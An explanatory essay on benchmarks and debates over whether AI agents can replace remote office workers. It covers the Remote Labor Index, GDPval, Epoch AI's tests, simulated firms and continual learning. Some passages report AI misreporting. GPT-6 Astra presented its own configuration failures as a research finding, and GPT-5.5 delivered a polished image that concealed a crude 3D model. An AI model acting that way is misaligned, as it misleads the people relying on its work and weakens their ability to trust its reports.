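Manus, the best of the six agents tested in October 2025, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. The projects it completed were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

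Scores have since risen quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best AI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | Manus | 2.5% |
| **February 2026** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| **Mid 2026** | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| **November 2026** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this improvement came from giving the agents more time and better tools. In the first round they had one hour per project and little useful software. By mid 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. But these changes can't explain all of the improvement. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it had much more time and software than the first agents. Anthropic reports a score of 17.9% for Fable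 5.1, the model just before Fable 5.2.

### What 41% means for a client

A client who gives Fable 5.2 ten projects like those in the index can expect to accept about four of them. If each project has a 41.3% chance of success, the chance that all ten are acceptable is about one in 7,000, and the chance that none are is about one in 200. With Manus in 2025, the client would have needed to commission 40 projects to expect one success.

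The 41% is a better guide to how much of the freelance market AI could take over than to how any one client would fare, because real clients don't order a random mixture of projects. Someone who needs ten sound effects might be able to use most of the AI's versions, while someone who needs ten sets of architectural drawings might have to reject them all.

Whether it's worth trying the AI first depends on its price. Suppose the AI costs $150 a project, the most the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5, and the client hires a freelancer to redo the six projects it fails.

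| Freelancer's price per project | Ten freelance projects | AI first, then six freelance projects |
|---|---|---|
| **$200 (the median)** | $2,000 | $2,700 |
| **$633 (the average)** | $6,330 | $5,298 |

The client saves about $1,000 on the average project mix but loses $700 if all ten projects are at the median price. Using the AI saves money when a freelancer would charge more than about $360, and a cheaper model or a higher success rate would lower that threshold.

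The client also has to find out which four projects succeeded. The original graders took 11 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with a professional's version, which a client hiring the AI wouldn't have. Some failures are hard to spot. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

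Scoring 100% would take more than ordinary professional competence, because a second competent freelancer given the same projects would probably do some of them worse than the first. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI could hold a job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve working in a team or talking to a client, such as tutoring. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

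The index is good evidence of how well an AI can do paid work through a computer, but it hardly tests whether the AI can learn a job or fit into a firm. The kind of worker it tests for is closer to Carmack's remote employees, rented for the day, than to Aschenbrenner's new hire.

### Office work judged by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations but smaller pieces of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a possible customer. The AI receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant health standards online, and delivers the quote as another spreadsheet.

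Experts then compare the AI's work with a human professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, which add up to the 74% that Brand and Burnham report.

Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons, more than twice as often as they preferred the human professional's (26%). The other 14% were ties. If the AI and the professionals were equally good and tied as often, each would win 43% of comparisons, so the AI would win or tie 57%, compared with the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro achieved.

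This is strong evidence that AI can do many of the tasks in office jobs, but much weaker evidence that it can do the jobs themselves, because the people who wrote the tasks had already decided what needed doing and collected the information. A real account manager might first have to find out that the customer's budget is smaller than the request suggests. Also, about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed, such as one asking for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so an AI with web access can now look up what happened.

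### Measuring work by its length

The remote worker Aschenbrenner described could work alone for weeks, and METR's "time horizon" seems to be a direct way to measure how close AI is to that. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, and has an AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the AI's success rate, which tends to fall as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed 50% of the time.

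Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the length of the task doubles.

| Time the task takes a person | AI's odds of success | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **4 hours** | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| **16 hours** | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| **32 hours** | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| **160 hours (four working weeks)** | 1 to 10 | 9% |

An employer who needs an 80% success rate could give this AI only four hours of work at a time, even though its time horizon is two working days (16 hours). The 16 hours is how long a person would take. The AI might finish in ten minutes, so a long time horizon doesn't show that it can keep working for a long time.

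The method works only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is roughly true of programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay level or rise slightly as projects get longer. AI can finish in minutes some illustrations and programs that would take a person hours, but it fails at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving video game. The Center therefore decided not to calculate time horizons for the index.

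The length of a task also depends on who does it. The hospital-bed company's bookkeeper could explain April's freight costs in five minutes, while a newcomer might need two days to find the late invoices. An AI that can do two-day programming tasks might still fail at this one, because the newcomer spends most of those two days learning about the firm. A time horizon is therefore useful for tracking progress in programming, but a time horizon of one month would not mean that an AI could do every remote worker's job for a month.

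### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

A firm that tests AI on its own work can hold the AI to the same standard as its staff. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his regular tasks, as he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*. The agents failed at all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI expanded the experiment in October. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather information and use tools as well as produce the result. Epoch AI scored each result against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

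The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) emphasise in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round of tests on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

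The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. The tool-using agent in the earlier example made the same kind of mistake about April's freight costs.

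Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In the November round, models doing research reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

This is probably the best evidence that AI could not yet replace a remote office worker in November 2026, because the tasks are real and the graders know what the firm needs. One of its two important weaknesses is the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, models will always seem to fail at everything that remains.

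The standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Managers also revise drafts by employees, especially new ones, without concluding that they can't do the job. A fairer comparison would give the same tasks to several people in their first month and grade their first attempts with the same rubric.

### Simulated companies

Few firms would let researchers watch an AI make mistakes with real customers, so some researchers have built imaginary firms. In TheAgentCompany, an early example by Xu and colleagues, the AI works for a software company with internal websites, code repositories, a chat system and simulated coworkers. It can get some of its information by messaging a colleague, as the remote analyst did to find out about the late invoices.

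But TheAgentCompany doesn't reproduce the way an employee's mistakes on one day can cause trouble the next. *WorkWorlds* (2026) explains that the simulation creates or resets the environment for each task, so the tasks have no shared history. The simulated company also contains only the systems and data that the tasks need. A new hire at a real firm has to deal with years of old files, and different employees can see different parts of them.

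Several tests in 2026 made the simulated firm more demanding. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes one in which an AI works a simulated nine-hour day with nine workplace systems, a company handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. New work can arrive while the AI is busy. Software checks the result, and the AI passes only if it has done everything it was responsible for and nothing the firm prohibits.

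Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days, or 39 out of 56. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would have about a 16% chance of passing every day of a five-day week, so someone would have to check its work most weeks. That doesn't make the AI unemployable, since many good employees would probably also forget something or break a minor rule in a week.

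ORGWorld tests whether an AI can follow a firm's written rules. The late invoices would be harder because the handbook doesn't mention them. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a test closer to this problem, in which the AI has access to one employee's messages, calendar and files and has to work out for itself what needs doing. In one example, three training runs of an AI model finish, and a colleague asks about them. A laboratory rule allows staff to compare runs only if the runs used the same training data. The AI has to notice that the rule matters here, without being shown the right answer.

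In *OfficeTown* (2026), decisions and files from one assignment affect later ones. Simulated professionals delegate work to AI assistants, review it, request revisions and arrange what comes next. Training on data from the simulation improved AI models' scores on other tests, so simulated firms may supply some of the office training data that Patel asked about. If developers train on them, however, a high score in one will be weaker evidence of how well a model would work in a real office.

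Tests of longer projects usually give the AI the records of several weeks' work instead of making it work for several weeks. One of these, AA-Briefcase, contains thousands of Slack messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On a later version of the test, Fable 5.2 met 66% of the individual requirements. AA-Briefcase is a good test of finding facts in a firm's records, but the AI cannot question the people who wrote them or see how a decision turns out.

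A test of learning from experience would have to let the AI repeat a task and measure whether it improved. Epoch AI did this with a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, which the models play repeatedly while keeping their own notes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from their mistakes, possibly because they don't try enough different approaches. A player can choose among 32 broad types of card deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of the games meant for exploration. The models still struggled when they had a detailed strategy guide, so poor notes were not their only problem. However, playing a board game differs from office work, and people disagree about how much learning of this kind a remote job requires.

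Simulated firms can't show whether a company would have to reorganise to use AI, because their designers have already connected the AI to the files and tools, given it the right permissions and made sure its colleagues answer. At a real company, somebody has to set up this access, and colleagues may ignore the AI's messages.

### Why the scores are so different

The tests differ in what they give the AI as well as in how hard the work is.

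| Test | What the AI receives and delivers | Who or what grades it | Scores | Parts of the description it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote Labor Index** | A client's brief and files; a finished project | Three people, by majority | 2.5% of projects in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 | Paid work, using a computer |
| **GDPval** | Instructions and sometimes files; usually a document or spreadsheet | Experts who choose between the AI's work and a person's | "Approaching" experts in 2025, 74% wins or ties in February 2026 | Paid work |
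| **Epoch AI's own tasks** | A real assignment from the firm; an article, graphic or analysis | People, with the firm's requirements | 65% of requirements in October 2026, about 82% in November, with no task passed | Paid work, using a computer, a little of learning the firm's standards |
| **ORGWorld** | A handbook, systems and colleagues; a completed workday | Software | 69.6% of days in December 2026 | Using a computer, following a firm's rules |

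The largest gap in February 2026 was between GDPval (74%) and the Remote Labor Index (4%). Brand and Burnham suggested two reasons: the freelance projects take people longer, and AI is worse at images, sound and video than at text. The Center for AI Safety later found that longer freelance projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, which counts against the first reason. The kind of work is therefore the better explanation, so neither score applies directly to the financial analyst, who makes spreadsheets like those in GDPval but spends much of her time on work that GDPval leaves out.

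A model can be good at operating a computer and still do poorly on the freelance projects. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra completed 79.5% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but only 20.8% of the freelance projects.

Another difference is how much of the work somebody has done in advance. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide the necessary information and little else. This is realistic for a freelancer, who often gets a complete brief, but less so for an employee. Most of the analyst's work in explaining April's costs is finding the late invoices.

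The third test Brand and Burnham examined, APEX-Agents, has less tidy files. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law, and the AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files and unrelated projects. The best model scored 30% in February, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. But reviewers had deliberately made the tasks harder for AI, so the untidy files may not be the main reason for the low score.

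The same work can also look good or bad depending on how a test counts partial success. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and an AI has an 82% chance of meeting each one. It will meet about 16 of them on average, but if the chances are independent, it will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. Raising the chance for each requirement to 95% would raise that figure to 36%. A model can therefore improve steadily for years while almost never completing a task, then quickly become able to complete many. This is one reason to take the 82% in Epoch AI's test seriously even though no model passed.

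Rankings also depend on the kind of work tested. Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's test, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, because they expect advanced AI to matter most in a few valuable fields. That is a good reason to choose different tasks for tracking the most advanced models, but a poor one for testing whether AI can do remote jobs in general, since ordinary jobs make up most of the work that could be automated.

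Finally, scores depend on the grader. Because human grading is slow, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall score for older models matched the human graders'. The Center then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8.3% | 18.8% |

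The judge put the models in nearly the right order but more than doubled their scores. The Center thinks this happened because checking a project requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at it from several sides. A company that used one AI to check another's work could have the same problem, and it would have no human scores to compare against.

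## Whether an AI can learn a job and fit into a firm like a new hire

A simulated workday can test whether an AI follows a firm's rules, but not whether it would be better at the job after six months or what a real firm would have to change to employ it. Aschenbrenner's remote worker would learn from experience and fit into a firm with few changes to how the firm works. Most older definitions of AGI didn't require an AI to do either. Most of the evidence on both points comes from people who have tried to use AI for work.

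### A first day that never ends

Steve Newman was one of the three people behind Writely, the web word processor that became Google Docs. In *I'm a Senior Software Engineer*, a Second Thoughts piece written when GPT-4 was the most advanced publicly available model, he asked what an AI would need in order to do his job.

Much of the job wasn't programming. After Google bought Writely, the team had to choose a system for storing documents, and one meeting covered 14 candidates. Newman spent weeks reading design documents and talking to the people who built and used the systems. Much of what he learned was out of date, and some people favoured the system they had built. The team chose Bigtable despite stories that it was slow and unreliable, and in hindsight that was clearly the right choice.

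Later, a new search feature needed about six times as much computing power as the team had planned. The engineers spent months looking for the cause. They would make a guess, change the program to record more data, wait a week or two, and find that the guess was wrong. They finally traced the problem to a few hundred files out of hundreds of millions. Newman gives the example of a sign-up sheet for a company picnic. If 1,000 people can see the sheet, they edit it 1,000 times in total, and it contains 1,000 words, the system has to make a billion index entries for that one file.

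A new engineer could not have learned about those files during onboarding, because nobody on the team knew about them. The engineers had to find the answer by doing the job.

Newman thought GPT-4 lacked several abilities that such work requires, including memory, which he discussed first, judgement, and a systematic way of exploring a problem. He compared language models to a person "perpetually in their first day on the job". GPT-4 could take in about 25,000 words at once, which he generously counted as a day's reading. Aschenbrenner's remedy for the onboarding problem was very long context. By Newman's measure, a model that accepts a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, has room for 30 days' reading, or about six working weeks.

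Having room for the information isn't enough, though. Newman observed that people remember things without looking for them, as when a programmer remembers that a proposed change would break another part of the program. The hospital-bed company's analyst does this when she sees a large shipment in May and thinks of June's costs.

Aschenbrenner also knew that reading differs from learning. People learn from a maths textbook by discussing it and by trying and failing at the problems until the idea "clicks", and practice turns what they have read into a lasting skill. He wrote in a note that models had no equivalent way to move what they learned in context into their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training. He expected developers to find one by having models practise on what they had read. His passage on onboarding mentions only long context, which makes the problem look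 easier than his note does.

### Patel's editors and the saxophone

Patel (2025) made the best-known case that this problem is serious. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten, even though these are short, text-only tasks that should suit them.

Patel was more troubled that the models stayed at five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, such as what his audience liked, and thinking about how to improve. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He argued that no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

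Models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first four or so paragraphs were bad, and he rewrote them. It then began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Anthropic's coding agent periodically summarised its work to avoid this problem, but it sometimes undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

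Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped in 2025, companies could collect enough data on each job to automate white-collar work within five years. But Patel concluded that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

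Miessler replied in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that Patel had a "Skill Issue" and was describing limits that exist only for people who don't fully use the technology. He thought a hundred hours of tinkering was too little. He may be right about what an expert could have achieved, but a hundred hours is two and a half working weeks, and a drop-in worker should not need more of a manager's time than that to produce decent transcripts.

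Mowshowitz made a better point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writing that once he works out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done." If an editor who has learned Patel's preferences leaves, Patel has to train another one, but he can keep a working set of instructions and give it to as many copies of the model as he likes. This makes slow teaching more worthwhile, though it doesn't help with work that nobody has managed to put into instructions.

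### Context, notes and retraining

In a February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei whether continual learning was necessary. According to a summary on Stellar Moments, Amodei argued that it might not be, because broad training already gives models general ability and a context of a million tokens may let them pick up the rest. Patel's example was a video editor with six months' experience. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 tokens a week, six months of work comes to about 6.2 million tokens, so a million-token context could hold only about a sixth of it. People also forget most of what they did six months ago, but a good editor remembers the useful part.

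Longer contexts would help, but they take much more computation. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so six times as much text takes about 36 times as many comparisons. Claude Fable 5.1's overcrowded chart in Epoch AI's test also suggests that access to information is not the only problem.

The AI could instead keep notes, which is cheaper. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining long context with good summaries and detailed documentation, in case developers never find a practical way to update a model's weights as it works. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of research on AI agents by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that an agent becomes like a colleague when it has a lasting workspace of files and tools and a library of "skills", which are reusable procedures for tasks. For example, after its mistake about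 April's freight costs, the hospital-bed company's AI could write a procedure for checking invoices against shipping records, and every later copy could follow it.

The saxophone comparison is a little unfair to this approach, because language models follow written instructions much better than beginners follow written advice about breathing. Patel himself thought summaries worked better in software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. The analyst's job falls somewhere between programming and music. The rule about freight fits in a sentence, and the AI could calculate how far off each department head's past estimates were, but it would be harder to write down how the finance director likes to hear bad news.

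The evidence that AI can keep notes is so far stronger than the evidence that it improves by using them. In Epoch AI's board game experiment, for example, the models showed little sign of learning from their notes. Zhang and colleagues found in June 2026 that agents' memory still often depended on temporary context, and that small errors accumulated over long tasks.

Developers could instead retrain the model on what happens at work, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is difficult. A language model trained only on new material tends to lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so developers normally retrain it on everything it has already learned plus the new material.

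Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Patel was too pessimistic about retraining. In a comment on Patel's essay, he suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that an AI could do the same through reinforcement learning, using feedback from coworkers and its own judgement of its results. He thought that AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but that both weaknesses were matters of degree and were shrinking.

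The second weakness matters a great deal in an ordinary office. The analyst explains costs 12 times a year and builds one budget, yet one conversation with the bookkeeper is enough to teach her about late freight invoices. A developer could collect 12,000 monthly reports from 1,000 companies, but only those from the analyst's company would reflect its undocumented habit. The developer would also have to keep one customer's secrets out of a model that that customer's competitors use.

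In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gave a similar example. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel agreed, but didn't think it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. In his view, human workers are valuable because they don't need a separate training process for each task.

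Some companies are trying to make such training routine. Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* features the start-up Trajectory, which wants to improve agents using records of their work, most of which companies now throw away. Sequoia is an investment firm, and a start-up's goals are weak evidence that the method works, but the example does show that businesses see the same gap as Patel.

### Will AI solve learning before it automates research?

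One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* replied to Patel that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning. He gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. In *AI 2027*, developers retrain their models weekly, then daily, partly on records of real work. AI also speeds up research, so a discovery that would otherwise have come in 2032 happens much sooner.

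Patel found it very implausible that AI systems doing research could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century without even a child's ability to learn. Greenblatt, by contrast, expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans. It could make up for slow learning with far more data and computing power. AI research suits this approach because many experiments give a clear result.

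Patel also pointed out that AI companies were paying experts to build practice environments where models could learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. If the companies expected to have an AI that could learn any program on the job, he argued, they wouldn't need to teach it each one beforehand. This is weak evidence. Excel is the same at every firm, so it makes sense to teach it once, as Patel acknowledged. And a company that expected to have such an AI in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime.

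Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. On this view, the AI worker will get better at learning the job gradually, with no obvious day when it can first learn like a new hire.

### Why economic value might jump

Aschenbrenner expected the benefits of AI to arrive much more suddenly. He thought the drop-in worker would need little of the integration work he called "schlep", and might arrive before firms had finished that work for earlier models. Much of the economic gain would then come at once, in what he called a "sonic boom".

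Suppose the hospital-bed company can buy a better AI every year. Each model's work is worth twice as much as the previous model's, but the first two models are expensive to integrate into the company.

| Per job | First model | Second model | Drop-in worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of the AI's work in a year** | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| **Cost of fitting it in** | $40,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
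| **Net gain if the set-up lasts one year** | -$25,000 | -$10,000 | $58,000 |
| **Net gain if the set-up lasts three years** | $5,000 | $50,000 | $178,000 |

If each new model makes the previous set-up useless, the company sensibly ignores the first two. Its gain then goes from nothing to $58,000 a year per job, even though AI has improved steadily. If the set-up lasts three years, the company starts with the first model and its gain grows more gradually.

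The size of the jump therefore depends on how much of the earlier work firms can reuse. They can probably reuse much of it. A later model can read an earlier one's notes and use the same connections to the firm's databases, and better records and clearer procedures should help any model. This makes a smaller jump more likely than Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, although a sharp fall in set-up costs could still cause a large one.

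Patel expected a large jump in value for a different reason. Copies of an AI that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so one system could in effect learn every job in the economy. But he expected companies to release imperfect versions first, so much of that value might also arrive gradually.

### Would a human-like AI spread slowly?

In December 2025, Patel argued that companies had adopted so little AI outside programming because the models lacked the necessary abilities. He reasoned that a human-like AI would be easy to adopt. People often said that new technology takes a long time to spread, but he called this explanation "cope", meaning an excuse.

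Patel thought a company could take on an AI with human abilities much more easily than a person. The AI could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes and acquire the skills of the company's other AI workers. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell which applicants are good, while a company that already had a good AI worker could start another copy. Patel quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, experienced immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and argued that AGI would be able to do the same things.

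Patel also pointed to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower because their models were nowhere near as capable. In July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), he had compared OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $10 billion with the trillions he would expect from true AGI. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, OpenAI's revenue was about 3.3 orders of magnitude lower, and Anthropic's $47 billion in May 2026 was about 2.6 orders lower. The gap is still very large, but it is closing quickly, and revenue understates how much work AI does if AI work is priced lower than human work.

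The comparison with immigrants is imperfect because firms and laws are already set up for human workers. A person can hold a professional licence, sign a contract and be held responsible for a mistake. Even a skilled foreign doctor, though, may have to wait years for permission to practise. An AI as able as a human accountant might still need a person to sign the accounts.

### The case that organisations set the pace

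Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, think adoption would be slow even if the models were much better. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they argued that AI affects the economy only as firms develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and as laws and customs adapt. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread this way. They were "extremely skeptical" that agents could be drop-in replacements for workers, usable without careful testing and integration.

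They also argued that whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs doesn't depend only on the AI. An AI couldn't do everything a medical researcher does unless society let it run large experiments on people, which they thought society shouldn't allow. They believed similar obstacles arise in virtually every job. At the hospital-bed company, an AI that finds an overpayment can't recover the money if only a named manager may contact the bank.

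This argument is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which described AI as potentially transformative, but in the way that electricity was. They did not claim that models already had every ability they needed. They made essentially the same complaint as Patel, noting that if a model learned to use a new piece of software with one customer's help, the next customer would have to provide the same help.

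By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought the pace would depend more on human and organisational change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with an easily checked answer and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that agents had written. These rejections show a shortage of ability, so the three researchers disagree with Patel less than a contrast between "missing ability" and "slow organisations" implies.

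Kapoor and colleagues don't treat organisations as fixed, either. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they next ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient. A firm that followed this advice would change how it works to get more out of AI, whereas the drop-in worker is attractive because the firm wouldn't have to change.

### What firms' use of agents shows

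The two explanations for slow adoption lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If ability is missing | If organisations set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| **A much better model comes out, and a firm changes nothing else** | The firm soon gives it much more work | Little changes until the firm redesigns its work |
| **Two firms use the same model, but only one redesigns its work** | Both gain about the same | The firm that redesigned its work gains much more |
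| **A skilled human temp gets the same access and authority as the AI** | The temp succeeds where the AI fails | The same obstacles delay them both |

Firms have adopted agents fastest in programming, which fits both explanations. Models are especially good at it, as Patel would predict. Software teams also had less to reorganise, because they already had automated tests, a record of every change and a habit of reviewing each other's code.

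How often people intervene is better evidence that agents lack the ability to do a job. People often had to step in during longer tasks even at OpenAI, which has strong reasons to organise itself around agents. Epoch AI's tests also had no slow approval process, and no model met the employee standard.

Administrators have to decide which channels and tools Claude Tag can use, but they make similar decisions about new hires, so these permissions are weaker evidence that a firm has to reorganise to use the AI. The extra work is connecting the systems and setting rules for an AI that many people share.

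The need to review the AI's work is a larger change. *I Think AGI Just Happened* (Miessler, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a webinar on Claude Tag, advised customers to brief it like a capable new hire, let it own the process and then "verify the result". If checking a report takes a quarter as long as writing it, reviewing the work of four AI analysts is a full-time job for one person. A firm might accept this at first, as it does with new employees, but the arrangement becomes permanent if the firm never trusts the AI enough to check its work less. This is one reason the dispute about whether an AI can learn a job also matters to whether it can fit into a firm.

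A firm may have to change how it assigns responsibility even when the AI's work is good. Anthropic tells Cowork's users that they remain responsible for what it does, so a firm has to decide who answers for each agent. Neely (2026) argues in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* that AI's ability is now rarely the constraint inside organisations. He blames approval chains and rules about procurement and who may make decisions, some of which he calls "habit wearing a compliance badge". A better model wouldn't remove those rules by itself. Neely advises organisations and offers no data, and he accepts that firms may regret removing controls too quickly.

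There are also signs that redesigning work helps, such as the two employees who direct agents at Aschenbrenner's fund and the help OpenAI's engineers give Frontier's customers. Both examples come from people with an interest in AI's success. Neither includes a similar firm that used the same models without redesigning its work, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the redesign.

AI's lack of ability probably explains more of the slow adoption in long, open-ended jobs such as the analyst's, while obstacles within organisations probably explain more of it in routine work that AI already does well. The third prediction in the table would be the easiest to test. The hospital-bed company could hire a temp for a month and give them exactly what it gave the AI. If the temp built a good budget and the AI didn't, the company's approval chain couldn't be the reason the AI failed.

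### Was integration the missing piece?

Miessler argued in July 2026 that AI could already replace workers and had lacked only a convenient way into the firm. He defines AGI as an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and he was 85% sure that Claude Tag had achieved it. He wrote that the breakthrough was a connection to Slack rather than the better model everyone had been waiting for.

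Miessler imagined a coordinator called Chris who has been with a company for 13 years. A manager about to fire him asks Claude to read all his emails, documents, Slack messages and meeting transcripts, work out what he does, and take it over. Thirty-seven minutes later, Claude reports that Chris wrote three reports a week, sent 48 emails and coordinated 18 meetings, and that it has scheduled all of this work to continue without him. Miessler said a company could already have done this with a team of AI experts and weeks or months of preparation, whereas with Claude Tag it takes one request.

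If he is right about the preparation, cheaper integration alone could cause something like Aschenbrenner's jump. In the earlier example, the second model's work is worth $30,000 a year, but the model costs $40,000 to integrate. Cutting that cost to $2,000 turns a first-year loss of $10,000 into a gain of $28,000, even though the model is no better.

But better integration can't make up for work that isn't good enough. Miessler had read Anthropic's documentation and watched its webinar, but neither those sources nor the invented example of Chris shows that the AI's reports would be as good as Chris's. Epoch AI later gave more capable models the tools and information for real tasks, and the models still fell short. Those results don't rule out Miessler's claim for jobs simpler than an Epoch AI researcher's, but they show that integration wasn't the only thing missing.

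The records might not cover all of Chris's job either. They would show that he coordinated 18 meetings, but they might not show that he avoided putting two managers who disliked each other in the same meeting. Claude could ask him about such things before he left, as a good replacement would, but he might not want to help.
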